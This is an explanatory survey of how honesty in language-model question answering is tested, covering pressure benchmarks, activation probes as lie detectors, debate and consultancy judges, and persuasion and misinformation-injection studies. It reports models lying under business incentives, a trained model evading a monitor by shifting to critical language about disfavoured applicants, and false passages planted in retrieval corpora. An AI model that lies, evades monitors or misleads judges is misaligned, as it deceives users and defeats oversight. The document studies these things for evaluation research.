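# Using human-written and model-written evidence to test the honesty of question answering systems under adversarial training

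## What honesty means for a question answering system, and how it is checked

A question answering system is a computer program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Developers now build most such systems on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They then train the model further on ratings of its answers. The system may give a false answer because it lacks the correct one. It may also have the correct answer but return something else, because the question came with pressure or because its training rewarded answers that pleased the rater. Giving the system more knowledge fixes only the first problem.

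Research on honesty concerns cases where a system withholds a correct answer it could have given. These cases are hard to test for, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the system withheld the correct one or was unable to produce it. Testing is harder still when developers use the test as a training signal, since a system can learn to pass it without becoming more honest.

### Honest answers and true answers

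An honest answer reports what the system itself represents as true, whether or not that matches the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing the system's statement S, its belief B, and the ground truth T. The system is honest where S = B and accurate where B = T.

Suppose a system has in its context (the text a model has available when it answers) the full text of a science-fiction story that takes about forty minutes to read. A user asks whether the navigator knew before launch that the ship carried too little fuel to return. The correct answer is yes. In an early scene, she reads the fuel log and closes it without a word. Much later, when the crew learns of the shortage, she tells them she is as shocked as they are. A judge who has not read the story has to decide whether to accept the system's answer.

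| | Honest: the answer matches what the system represents as true | Dishonest: the answer contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | The system has connected the log scene with the question. It answers yes. | The system has taken the navigator's shock at face value, so it represents the answer as no. The user plainly wants a yes, and it answers yes. |
| False answer | The system has taken the navigator's shock at face value. It answers no. | The system has connected the log scene with the question. The user plainly wants a no, and it answers no. |

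True but dishonest answers are easy to overlook. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and note that these can be objectively true. A grader with an answer key would give such a statement full marks. But a system that says what the user wants to hear, even when it believes otherwise, will give a false answer when its own belief is correct.

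Confusing the rows of the table with its columns has caused problems in practice. Ren and colleagues argue that many published tests of honesty measure accuracy instead, so more knowledgeable models look more honest. Across 27 models, they found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). The models dated from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not hold for later ones.

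Researchers disagree about what else honesty requires. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept, though in practice they build the intent into their scenarios rather than checking for it. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, drop the intent requirement. By their definition, a model lies if it names Toronto as the capital of France, even when a user has told it to answer incorrectly. They use this broad definition because it covers exactly the false statements that someone with access to the model, but no outside knowledge, could in principle detect.

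In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) use a stricter definition, under which an honest system answers the questions it can answer and admits ignorance on the rest. To decide which questions a system "knows", they sample several answers and measure the share that are correct. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, the honest response is the correct answer, and otherwise it is "I don't know". The system that misread the navigator's shock and answered no would probably fail this standard, while Ren and colleagues would count it as honest but mistaken. The stricter definition usefully penalises unfounded confidence, but it again mixes the two axes of the table, so it is a poor test of whether a system withheld something.

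### Showing that the system knew better

Evaluators cannot observe a model's belief directly, so they infer it from behaviour, usually by asking about the same fact in two settings. MASK contains 1,500 examples, each with a neutral prompt about a proposition and a pressure prompt that makes a false answer about it convenient. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, and for yes/no propositions they add two indirect questions to check whether related answers agree. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the point and do not count anything it states under pressure as a lie. Another language model records which side each reply commits to, and evasive replies do not count as lies either.

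For the story, an evaluator would ask in a plain conversation whether the navigator knew, and perhaps what she read before launch. Then a user who has said that his thesis depends on her innocence would ask the same question. If the system consistently answered yes in the plain conversation but clearly told the thesis writer no, that would count as a lie.

Labels made this way contain errors. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated labels matched 86.4% of the hand labels. They also removed the pressure on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and then asked it whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

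Models also choose their words partly at random, so a single pair of answers can mislead. In two of their test settings Wang and colleagues sample 20 answers to the neutral version of each question and keep the question only if at least 75% are correct. They then call the system honest on that question if

accuracy under pressure ≥ neutral accuracy − 20 percentage points.

A system that answers 18 of 20 neutral prompts correctly (90%) still passes if its accuracy falls to 70% under pressure, but fails if it falls to 50%. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a simpler variant with 146 test items, in which a lie is an answer that changes under harmful pressure, where the prompt implies a harmful use for the correct answer.

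Another way to establish knowledge is to place the correct answer in the system's context. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that one of MASK's six kinds of pressure prompt does this. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) privately supplies the facts and encourages a false account of them, and no separate belief question follows. Hollinsworth and colleagues also accept clear evidence in the context as proof of belief, along with the answer to a neutral question and a belief that training must have instilled. Relying on context seems reasonable for a one-line database result, but it is much less safe for a forty-minute story, where the system can miss the significance of the log scene even though the scene is in its context.

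*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) combines both precautions in a benchmark, KnownLieBench. A model plays a customer-service agent with access to a customer's record and the company's policy. Before any conversation begins, the evaluators use a neutral prompt to ask the model what the customer is entitled to, and they keep only the cases it answers correctly. The model then receives a private business objective that favours denying the claim, but no instruction to lie. Denial is correct in 48 of the 112 cases, so the evaluators can check that neither the model nor the grader treats every refusal as a lie.

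Lying rates varied widely across the eighteen models tested. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lied in fewer than 2% of cases in which the customer was owed something, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in between 9% and 16% of cases under the incentive alone, and in more than 85% when the prompt told it to lie. An evaluator who only instructs models to lie therefore measures their ability to lie, which is a poor guide to whether they will lie without the instruction.

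### What a changed answer leaves open

A system that answers correctly in a neutral setting and falsely under pressure has probably stated something it represents as false, but there are other possible explanations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe several in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, with some cases taken from the same benchmarks.

The pressure prompt may have changed the system's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They did not have this difficulty when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, and they conclude that the plain statement had changed what the model believed about itself. The thesis writer could change a system's belief by accident. If he adds that the story's author has denied in an interview that the navigator ever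 read the log, a system that switches its answer to "no" may be responding honestly to new evidence. Ren and colleagues left such prompts out of MASK for that reason.

Role-play is harder to exclude. One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance and stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice, which reads much more like fiction than an attempt to fool anybody. When asked who would most likely have written such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers. In another test, the prompt claimed that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B picked a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which would be unlikely if it were trying to deceive.

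A false answer can also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, where nothing suggests that the model is trying to make Alice believe anything. Wang and colleagues use a broad definition that avoids questions of intent by counting any knowing falsehood as a lie, whatever its purpose. The definition still depends on what the model believes, and they concede that a model may hold different beliefs in different contexts, none of them its "real" belief.

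These objections all concern false alarms, but the test can also miss lies, which matters more for adversarial training. A system that lies by saying no to both the neutral question and the thesis writer gives the same answers as one that honestly misread the story. Smith and colleagues point out that more questions of the same kind may not expose a lie that a model tells consistently. A pass therefore means only that the pressures tried did not change the answer. The rule of Wang and colleagues also discards questions that the system gets wrong in the neutral setting, so it never examines true but dishonest answers. Comparing S with B, as MASK does, can catch them.

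### A judge who reads evidence and a probe that reads activations

Only an evaluator who controls the conversation can run the two-setting test. In ordinary use, a person has one answer and must decide whether to rely on it. Two kinds of check can help with that decision.

A judge is a person or a model that decides, with or without evidence, whether an answer is correct. Evidence here means text, written by a person or a model, that is offered for or against the answer, either as quotations from a source or as arguments. The story about the navigator copies a setup that Bowman (2023) describes in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. His group at New York University works with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. People given only about a minute to search the text still answer wrongly, so keyword matching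 is not enough. In a procedure called debate, two speakers argue for opposing answers and choose short excerpts to show the judge. An excerpt from the log scene would point the judge towards yes, and a judge who saw only the navigator's protestations would lean towards no.

Judges assess whether an answer is true, so even a perfect judge would accept a "yes" that is true but dishonest, and would reject an honest "no" from a system that had misread the story. Checking whether an answer matches what the system represents requires examining the system itself, and a probe is one way to do this that takes little compute.

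As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and they carry whatever information the model is using at that point. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and scores the answer as true or false, or as honest or deceptive. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation hᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

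score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)).

The probe's weights come from training on labelled truth, meaning answers that a trusted source has already marked true or false, or on answers marked honest or deceptive. People can use the finished probe without having read the story. If the weights have picked up the right pattern, which has to be checked separately, the probe will give the dishonest "no" a high deception score even when every excerpt shown to the judge supports that answer. In a small pilot, KnownLieBench measured an internal signal of entitlement in two models and found that it was lower when the prompt told the model to deny the claim. The paper warns against treating that signal as a direct measure of belief.

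A probe used to flag deceptive answers is called a lie detector. Its user has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags any answer that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. For example, three deceptive answers might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags two of the deceptive answers and none of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 makes it flag all three deceptive answers, but also one honest answer.

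AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores above a randomly chosen honest one. The six answers above make nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The deceptive answer has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

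A high AUROC does not by itself make a detector usable. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe larger than a linear one on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them was lying. The probe's AUROC was 0.995, and at the threshold they used, it caught 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 3% of honest answers. If those rates held in ordinary use and 100 of every 10,000 answers were deceptive, the detector would flag 94 lies and 297 honest answers, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

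### Two senses of adversarial training

Adversarial training has two meanings in this field. In one, a judge or a probe scores a system's answers, and developers train the system to make better-scoring answers more likely. Bowman's speakers, which are models that argue for competing answers, learn this way. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A at the end, the model arguing for A gets a small positive reward and the model arguing for B gets a small negative one.

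The system with the story would receive more reward whenever the judge accepted its answer or the probe gave the answer a low score for deception. It could earn that reward by answering honestly or by learning what the judge and probe miss. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment on loan applications in which biased data rewarded a model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The trained model described applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, and the monitor did not catch it. A model can learn to do this without planning to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their lie detectors would still work if they were used to set the reward in training.

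The other meaning of adversarial training is training on failures that an adversary finds. A person or a model searches for questions that the system gets wrong. Developers add those questions to the training data with correct answers and retrain the system, and then the search starts again. An adversary might discover that the system fails whenever a character's words contradict her earlier actions, as the navigator's do, and write many more questions of that type.

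This second procedure depends on someone who can recognise a wrong answer and supply the right one. Optimising against a check needs only the check's result, so developers can do it on questions whose answers nobody knows. On those questions, they have no independent way to notice that the system has learned to satisfy a mistaken check.

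## Collecting evidence written by people and by models

A judge who has not read the story about the navigator sees only what an author includes. An evaluator collecting this evidence must decide whether authors may argue in their own words or only quote, whether the judge gets evidence for one answer or for each, whether people or models write it, and whether the judge can check it against a source. Any of these choices can lead a judge to the wrong verdict, so an evaluator who changes two at once cannot tell which one caused the error.

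### Quotation or free argument

An author who may only quote the story can choose a misleading passage but cannot invent one. A program can mark quotations that exactly match the text, so the judge need not trust the author about what the story contains. But a quotation can be hard to interpret without an explanation. For example, a judge who reads only that the navigator closed a log without a word may not see why it matters. An author who writes freely can explain that the log recorded the fuel for the return journey, but an author arguing the other side can also falsely claim that it came from an earlier voyage.

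Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, used quotation alone and had models choose the sentences. They worked with two sets of English reading exams, RACE, which has four options per question, and DREAM, which has three. They began by training a judge model to answer from the full passage. They then gave each option to a separate agent, a program that looks for the sentence that best supports its option. For option i, the agent picks the sentence s that maximises

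p(i | s, Q, A),

the probability that the judge model gives to option i when it sees the question Q, the options A and the sentence s instead of the passage. To pick a second sentence, the agent keeps the first and tries every sentence in the passage alongside it.

For the navigator's story, the agent for "yes" would show the judge model one sentence at a time. The judge model might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 after a sentence about the launch and 0.8 after the sentence about the log, so the agent would choose the one about the log. The agent for "no" would probably choose the navigator's claim to be shocked. Neither agent needs to be told which answer is true. Perez and colleagues also trained agents to predict the judge model's response without querying it each time, and this training didn't require the correct answers either.

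People then took the judge model's place. They answered 100 questions from each exam set after reading the question, the options and a single sentence. For comparison, human annotators also picked the strongest sentence for each option. These are the results on RACE, with the learned agent that did best overall:

| Who chose the sentence | Readers who picked the supported option when it was right | Readers who picked it when it was wrong |
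|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence) | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| A person | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| A learned agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |

One genuine sentence from the passage roughly doubled the share of readers who chose a given wrong answer. Verifying quotes therefore prevents fabrication, but genuine quotes can still be very misleading. Even in 2019, the model was about as good as people at this task, which only required selecting a sentence.

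Agents that searched exhaustively for evidence to sway a judge model persuaded human readers slightly less often than agents that had learned to predict that model's judgments. Across both right and wrong options, readers picked the option the agent supported 38.4% of the time with the search agent and 42.0% with the best learned agent. Perez and colleagues suggest that exhaustive search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the judge model for reasons no person would find convincing. An evaluator who uses a model to select evidence should therefore test that evidence on readers other than that model.

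### Evidence for one answer or for each

Showing a judge evidence for only one answer tests how much an author can change the judge's opinion. It also resembles ordinary use, where a person reads one answer and the reasons given for it. But the judge may never learn what the author left out. A second author who argues for the other answer has a reason to find the omitted passage.

When Perez and colleagues showed people the chosen sentences for all the answer options together, readers answered up to 73.2% of RACE questions correctly after reading about three sentences instead of eighteen. They reached 82.3% with the full passage and 52.5% with no passage. The choice of search agent mattered more on DREAM, where accuracy was 83.8% with one agent's sentences and 75.0% with another's. The first agent had found stronger sentences for right answers and weaker ones for wrong answers. Showing evidence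 for both sides is less useful if whoever argues for the false answer is equally good at finding support.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate, in which speakers presented evidence for both answers, with consultancy, in which one speaker defended a single answer that was wrong half the time. Speakers could argue freely and quote the story. The questions came from QuALITY and, as in the debates that Bowman described, only the speakers had read the story. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted verbatim quotations. For consultants, both limits were twice as high, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in either procedure.

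With human speakers, judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A consultant arguing for the navigator's innocence could avoid mentioning the log, whereas an opposing debater could quote it in the opening statement. Evidence also went unused in debates. In 46% of those that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence when it was needed.

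### Human and model authors

People can plan a deception around what a judge is likely to believe, but they are slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues used 19 people, most of them university debaters, and needed about seven months to collect 413 sessions. A model can produce as many arguments in an afternoon, but it may argue badly for answers it can identify as false, because developers train models to be helpful and honest. An evaluator who easily catches such a model may learn little about how well a better liar would do.

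That seems to have happened with GPT-4, which Michael and colleagues used for their AI speakers. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, and neither figure differed significantly from the results with people. But GPT-4 lied much less convincingly than people did. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Judges could tell from its clumsy lies that it had been assigned the wrong answer, but when it argued honestly, they couldn't be sure it wasn't lying more skillfully.

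GPT-4 also made poor use of the story. In debates, the two AI speakers together quoted 127 new characters per round out of a possible 500, compared with 362 for people. About 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. In consultancies, the figures were 26% for the model and 2% for people. Judges complained that it was hard to get the model to quote new passages. The comparison between GPT-4 and people is also imperfect, because the researchers added the AI speakers only in July 2023, five months after collection began, and the group of human debaters changed over that time. These results come from a 2023 model and are a poor guide to current ones.

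Later models are much more persuasive. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 anonymised debates, and independent raters judged that it won 51.2% of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments, committing publicly to their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

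In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. The software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a model or a human persuader, and they rated the position again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, with cash prizes for the best. The models moved opinions 8.2 points more than the online workers did, 5.6 more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than the elite debaters. In the fourth experiment, the model drew larger donations than canvassers raising money for a charity.

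The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments. By then, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Without restrictions, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' average length and speed, the models' 4.1-point lead over debaters who had practised against them fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Most of the apparent difference between human and model authors therefore came from how much they wrote and how fast. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

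Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of the models' advantage. Across the groups they compared, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But their own figures suggest that other factors matter too. Practice raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.5. The restricted models made about 12 claims per conversation but were no more persuasive than the practiced debaters.

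The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The experiments measured changes in opinion rather than correct verdicts, because policy questions have no agreed correct answers. Still, participants' failure to notice false claims is a strong reason to verify factual claims before a judge reads them.

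### Evidence in a system's own sources

An evaluator can also give evidence to the question answering system itself by adding documents to the sources it consults. A false document may change what the system believes, so these experiments measure how easily evidence misleads the system, not how readily the system lies.

*Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct comparison of human and model authors in this setting. The researchers started with about 2,000 Wikipedia passages that contain the answers to a standard set of questions. Online workers rewrote each passage to contradict the original while still looking realistic. A program built on BART, a small language model by current standards, produced more false versions by deleting phrases and filling the gaps with something different. The researchers then used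 five ways of mixing the false passages into a collection of a million genuine ones, and tested systems that search the collection before answering.

The following results are for DeBERTa-V3, the most accurate system tested when given only genuine passages. An answer is an exact match if its wording matches a reference answer.

| False passages in the collection | Number | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
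| None | 0 | 62.3% |
| Written by people | 2,023 | 58.2% |
| Model, replacing grammatical phrases | 19,796 | 50.9% |
| Model, replacing names, dates and similar items | 18,233 | 48.7% |
| All of the above | about 40,000 | 48.1% |
| Model, replacing the answers to the test questions | 10,101 | 29.5% |

The model-written passages caused more errors, but there were nine or ten times as many of them. To make the comparison fairer, Pan and colleagues gave each system one genuine passage, one false passage by a person and two by the model, and recorded which passage each wrong answer came from. Most came from the model's passages, but because the model wrote two of the three false passages, two thirds of the errors would have come from them even if the model and the people were equally deceptive. The researchers conclude only that people had no advantage. They suspect that the questions were too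 shallow for subtle writing to help. One worker cleverly changed "every day" to "every day but Sunday", but swapping a name or a date was enough to spoil most answers.

False passages misled people too. Human readers gave exact answers to 86.57% of questions when the genuine passage came with three unrelated ones, and to 69.13% when it came with the three false versions.

The same kind of edit can serve a different test. *ReEval* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to replace the answer in a genuine passage with a false one, then counted the false answer as correct, to test whether models rely on the text they receive. GPT-4 gave the new answer about 85% of the time on questions it had answered correctly from the original passage. Pan and colleagues would have counted most of those responses as failures. Whether a system should follow a document or reject it depends on what the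 evaluator has told it about the document, and the evaluator should settle that before scoring.

Work with models from 2025 and 2026 has mostly studied model-written evidence without a matched human author. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 draft support for a false claim, check the draft for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrite it until none remained. They asked other models to rate the claim's credibility from 1 to 5. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 with no evidence and 3.91 with evidence that had gone through three rounds of rewriting. With evidence from an earlier generation method, the average was 1.72. Part of the rise may be reasonable, because the evidence offers little that a reader could check, and human experts also judged 89.5% of it credible.

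Two other studies come closer to comparing human and model authors, but their texts also differ in other important ways. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that models are much worse at telling genuine news from false items when the false items are model-generated than when they come from an archive of fact-checked claims. For the two models tested on both kinds, the gap in credibility between true and false items was 1.80 and 1.48 points smaller with generated text. The paper notes that the two collections also differ in format, source and how easily a reader could verify them, so the result does not show that generation itself makes a text more deceptive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) keeps the health question the same and pairs human-written helpful and harmful documents with generated ones. But the generated documents are hostile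 rewrites of the helpful ones, so they differ from the human-written harmful documents in more than their author.

### What checking against a source can settle

Having the source text lets an evaluator independently catch fabricated quotations and false claims about it. This is the main reason to begin with stories and other closed texts, which contain all the evidence. In the hard cases for which people want these methods, the only evidence available may be something nobody can check, such as a lost log, an anonymous witness or a specialist's unpublished opinion. An evaluator can measure how persuasive such evidence is, but needs another way to establish whether it is true.

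Evidence also has to be checked for relevance, as well as truth. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model receives a true statement about the wrong time, place or person. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The true but irrelevant statement gives the wage a year later, and a false statement assigns that later figure to 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on questions the models had answered correctly without help. The true statement made them switch to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and the false one in 75.4%.

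When the models were also given the correct statement, the true but irrelevant one misled them in only 0.9% of cases, while the false one still misled them in 21.0%. The latter figure was 38.1% when the false statement came first and 3.9% when the correct one did.

In the navigator's story, an author could quote a line in which she admits that she has not looked at the fuel figures, but omit that it comes from a voyage years earlier. A program would confirm that the wording is accurate, so somebody who has read the story must also check that each quotation concerns the voyage in question. The automatic check is still worthwhile because plainly false statements have the larger effect.

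### A matched design for the navigator's story

The simplest way to separate who wrote a text from whether it is true is to collect four short texts about the same question. A person and a model each write one text arguing that the navigator knew and another arguing that she did not. All four texts follow the same rules, and each judge reads the question without having read the story.

| | Written by a person | Written by a model |
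|---|---|---|
| "Yes, she knew" (true) | Person–yes | Model–yes |
| "No, she did not" (false) | Person–no | Model–no |

The human and the model both have the whole story and the same instructions, including permission to mislead when arguing for "no". Each text is 700 to 750 characters long, with 200 to 250 of them in quotation, which is within the limits Michael and colleagues gave their debaters. A program rejects any quotation that does not match the story exactly. If an author removes words from the middle of a sentence, the two halves count as separate quotations, so nobody can turn "she did not say what she knew" into "she did not … know". A person who has read the story then checks that each passage concerns the right voyage. The evaluator also counts the factual claims, because texts of equal length can contain very different numbers of them. If the model refuses to argue for "no",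 the evaluator should record the refusal and not quietly drop the question.

To hide whether a person or a model wrote a text, all the texts should have the same layout and reach judges at the same moment, since the time an author takes can reveal something about the author. Michael and colleagues held back each debater's speech until both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer. After the verdict, the evaluator asks the judge to guess whether a person or a model wrote the text. If the guesses are clearly better than chance, any difference in results between human and model authors could come from the judge's opinion of models as well as from the writing.

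In the one-sided version, each judge reads one text and then states how likely each answer is. Let P(author, answer) be the average probability that judges give to the answer the text supports. Two comparisons isolate the author, because the answer stays the same:

P(model, yes) − P(person, yes)

P(model, no) − P(person, no).

A positive second difference would mean that the model is the more effective advocate for the falsehood. Two other comparisons keep the author the same and change the truth of the answer:

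P(person, yes) − P(person, no)

P(model, yes) − P(model, no).

One answer may look more plausible before anyone offers evidence, so another group of judges answers without any text, and the evaluator subtracts their result from the result with evidence. In the data that Perez and colleagues collected on RACE, readers who saw a sentence chosen by the learned agent picked the supported option 43.5 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. But the gap was already 36.7 points with no sentence, so only 6.8 points can be attributed to the sentence. The same calculation for human-chosen sentences gives 8.0 points. Whether a human or the agent chose the sentence made even less difference. With the agent's sentences, readers picked right options 0.5 points less often, and wrong options 0.7 points more often, than with the human-chosen ones.

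In the two-sided version, each judge reads one text for "yes" and one for "no". Either a person or the model can write each text, which gives four pairings. The pairings in which people wrote both texts, or the model wrote both, show how accurately judges choose the correct answer when the two sides are equally matched. If "yes" is correct, the evaluator can measure the effect of who wrote the false text by keeping Person–yes and comparing verdicts when it is paired with Person–no and with Model–no. Keeping the false text and changing the author of the true one measures the corresponding effect for honest evidence. Half the judges in every pairing should see "yes" first because of the order effects in *MisleadQA*.

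One story is enough to explain the design but not to run it. Its particular answer may be unusually easy to defend, and a judge who has read two texts about the navigator cannot come fresh to a third. The evaluator needs many stories, with "yes" true in half of them, and each judge should see each story only once. The number of verdicts also has to be larger than in much of the earlier work. Suppose that accuracy is really 84% in one condition and 74% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

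(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.10² ≈ 256

independent verdicts in each condition. Several verdicts on the same story are not fully independent, so the real number is higher.

Equal length makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the advantage that models had in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. Outside an experiment, nobody will limit a model to 750 characters. Adding a second set of texts, with the same checks on quotations but no length limit, would therefore be useful. If the model's "no" persuades judges only in the second set, limiting length might protect them, but if it persuades them in both, a limit will not be enough.

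## Judging answers with the help of evidence

A judge who has not read the navigator's story can evaluate the answer alone, question one advocate, read arguments from two advocates who disagree, or read one critique from someone who is free to agree with the answer. Each procedure gives the judge different information and makes a different mistake likely. Most research on these procedures grew out of the claim that a speaker who tells the truth in a debate has an advantage over one who lies.

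### Why honest arguments might win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI agents. Each agent answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

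In their example, a person wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to know about passports or compare every destination in the world. Each agent picks the objection most likely to defeat the other, so the judge has only one line of argument to follow.

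A judge can use this method to test a claim that is far too large to check directly, such as a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then divides it in the same way. After about thirty rounds, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

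Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one advocate, the same judge could settle only the problems in NP, whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

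"AI Safety via Debate" tests debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. Part of that gain came from requiring each program to name its digit at the start, so that the judge compared only two digits. When the dishonest program did not have to commit to a digit and the judge could choose any of the ten, accuracy was 74.4%, which is a fairer comparison with 59.4% and still favours honesty.

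The programs could choose misleading pixels, but they could not invent any. Irving and colleagues consider this restriction essential, and point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the coin is hidden. Verified quotations impose the same restriction in the navigator's story.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives several reasons to doubt that human judges will reward honesty. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and the honest speaker may need premises that the judge rejects. Unfamiliar terms can hide a flaw in a statement. Some questions require weighing many weak pieces of evidence together, while a debate pursues one line of argument. The paper also acknowledges that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. It leaves open whether people judge well enough for honesty to win, which it says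 experiments must settle, and reports only informal games with people.

In the original proposal for AI debate, both agents may argue for the same answer, so neither has to lie. Later experiments have mostly assigned the agents opposite answers, so one agent has to defend a false one.

### The answer alone

A judge who sees only the question and the proposed answer has to rely on prior knowledge and what sounds plausible. The likely mistake is to accept a false answer because it fits what the judge already believes. An evaluator still needs to measure how well judges do without evidence as a baseline, as in the matched design.

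In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested people and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023, on questions about the QuALITY stories. Each question had one right and one wrong option. Without access to the story, people chose correctly 60% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 48%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had evidently not memorised the answers.

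A model judge may start with much higher accuracy on questions of general knowledge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific developments. Before reading any arguments, people were right about 48% of the time and models about 80%. If such a model is 80% accurate after reading a debate, the debate may not have improved its accuracy at all.

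Judges can also be biased towards accepting or rejecting answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), model judges were shown a problem and a proposed solution without commentary. Judges from the Qwen and Gemini families accepted too many wrong solutions, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many right ones.

### One advocate

In consultancy, the judge hears only one side but can usually question the advocate. The main risk, as in the sessions of Michael and colleagues, is that the judge will miss evidence the advocate leaves out.

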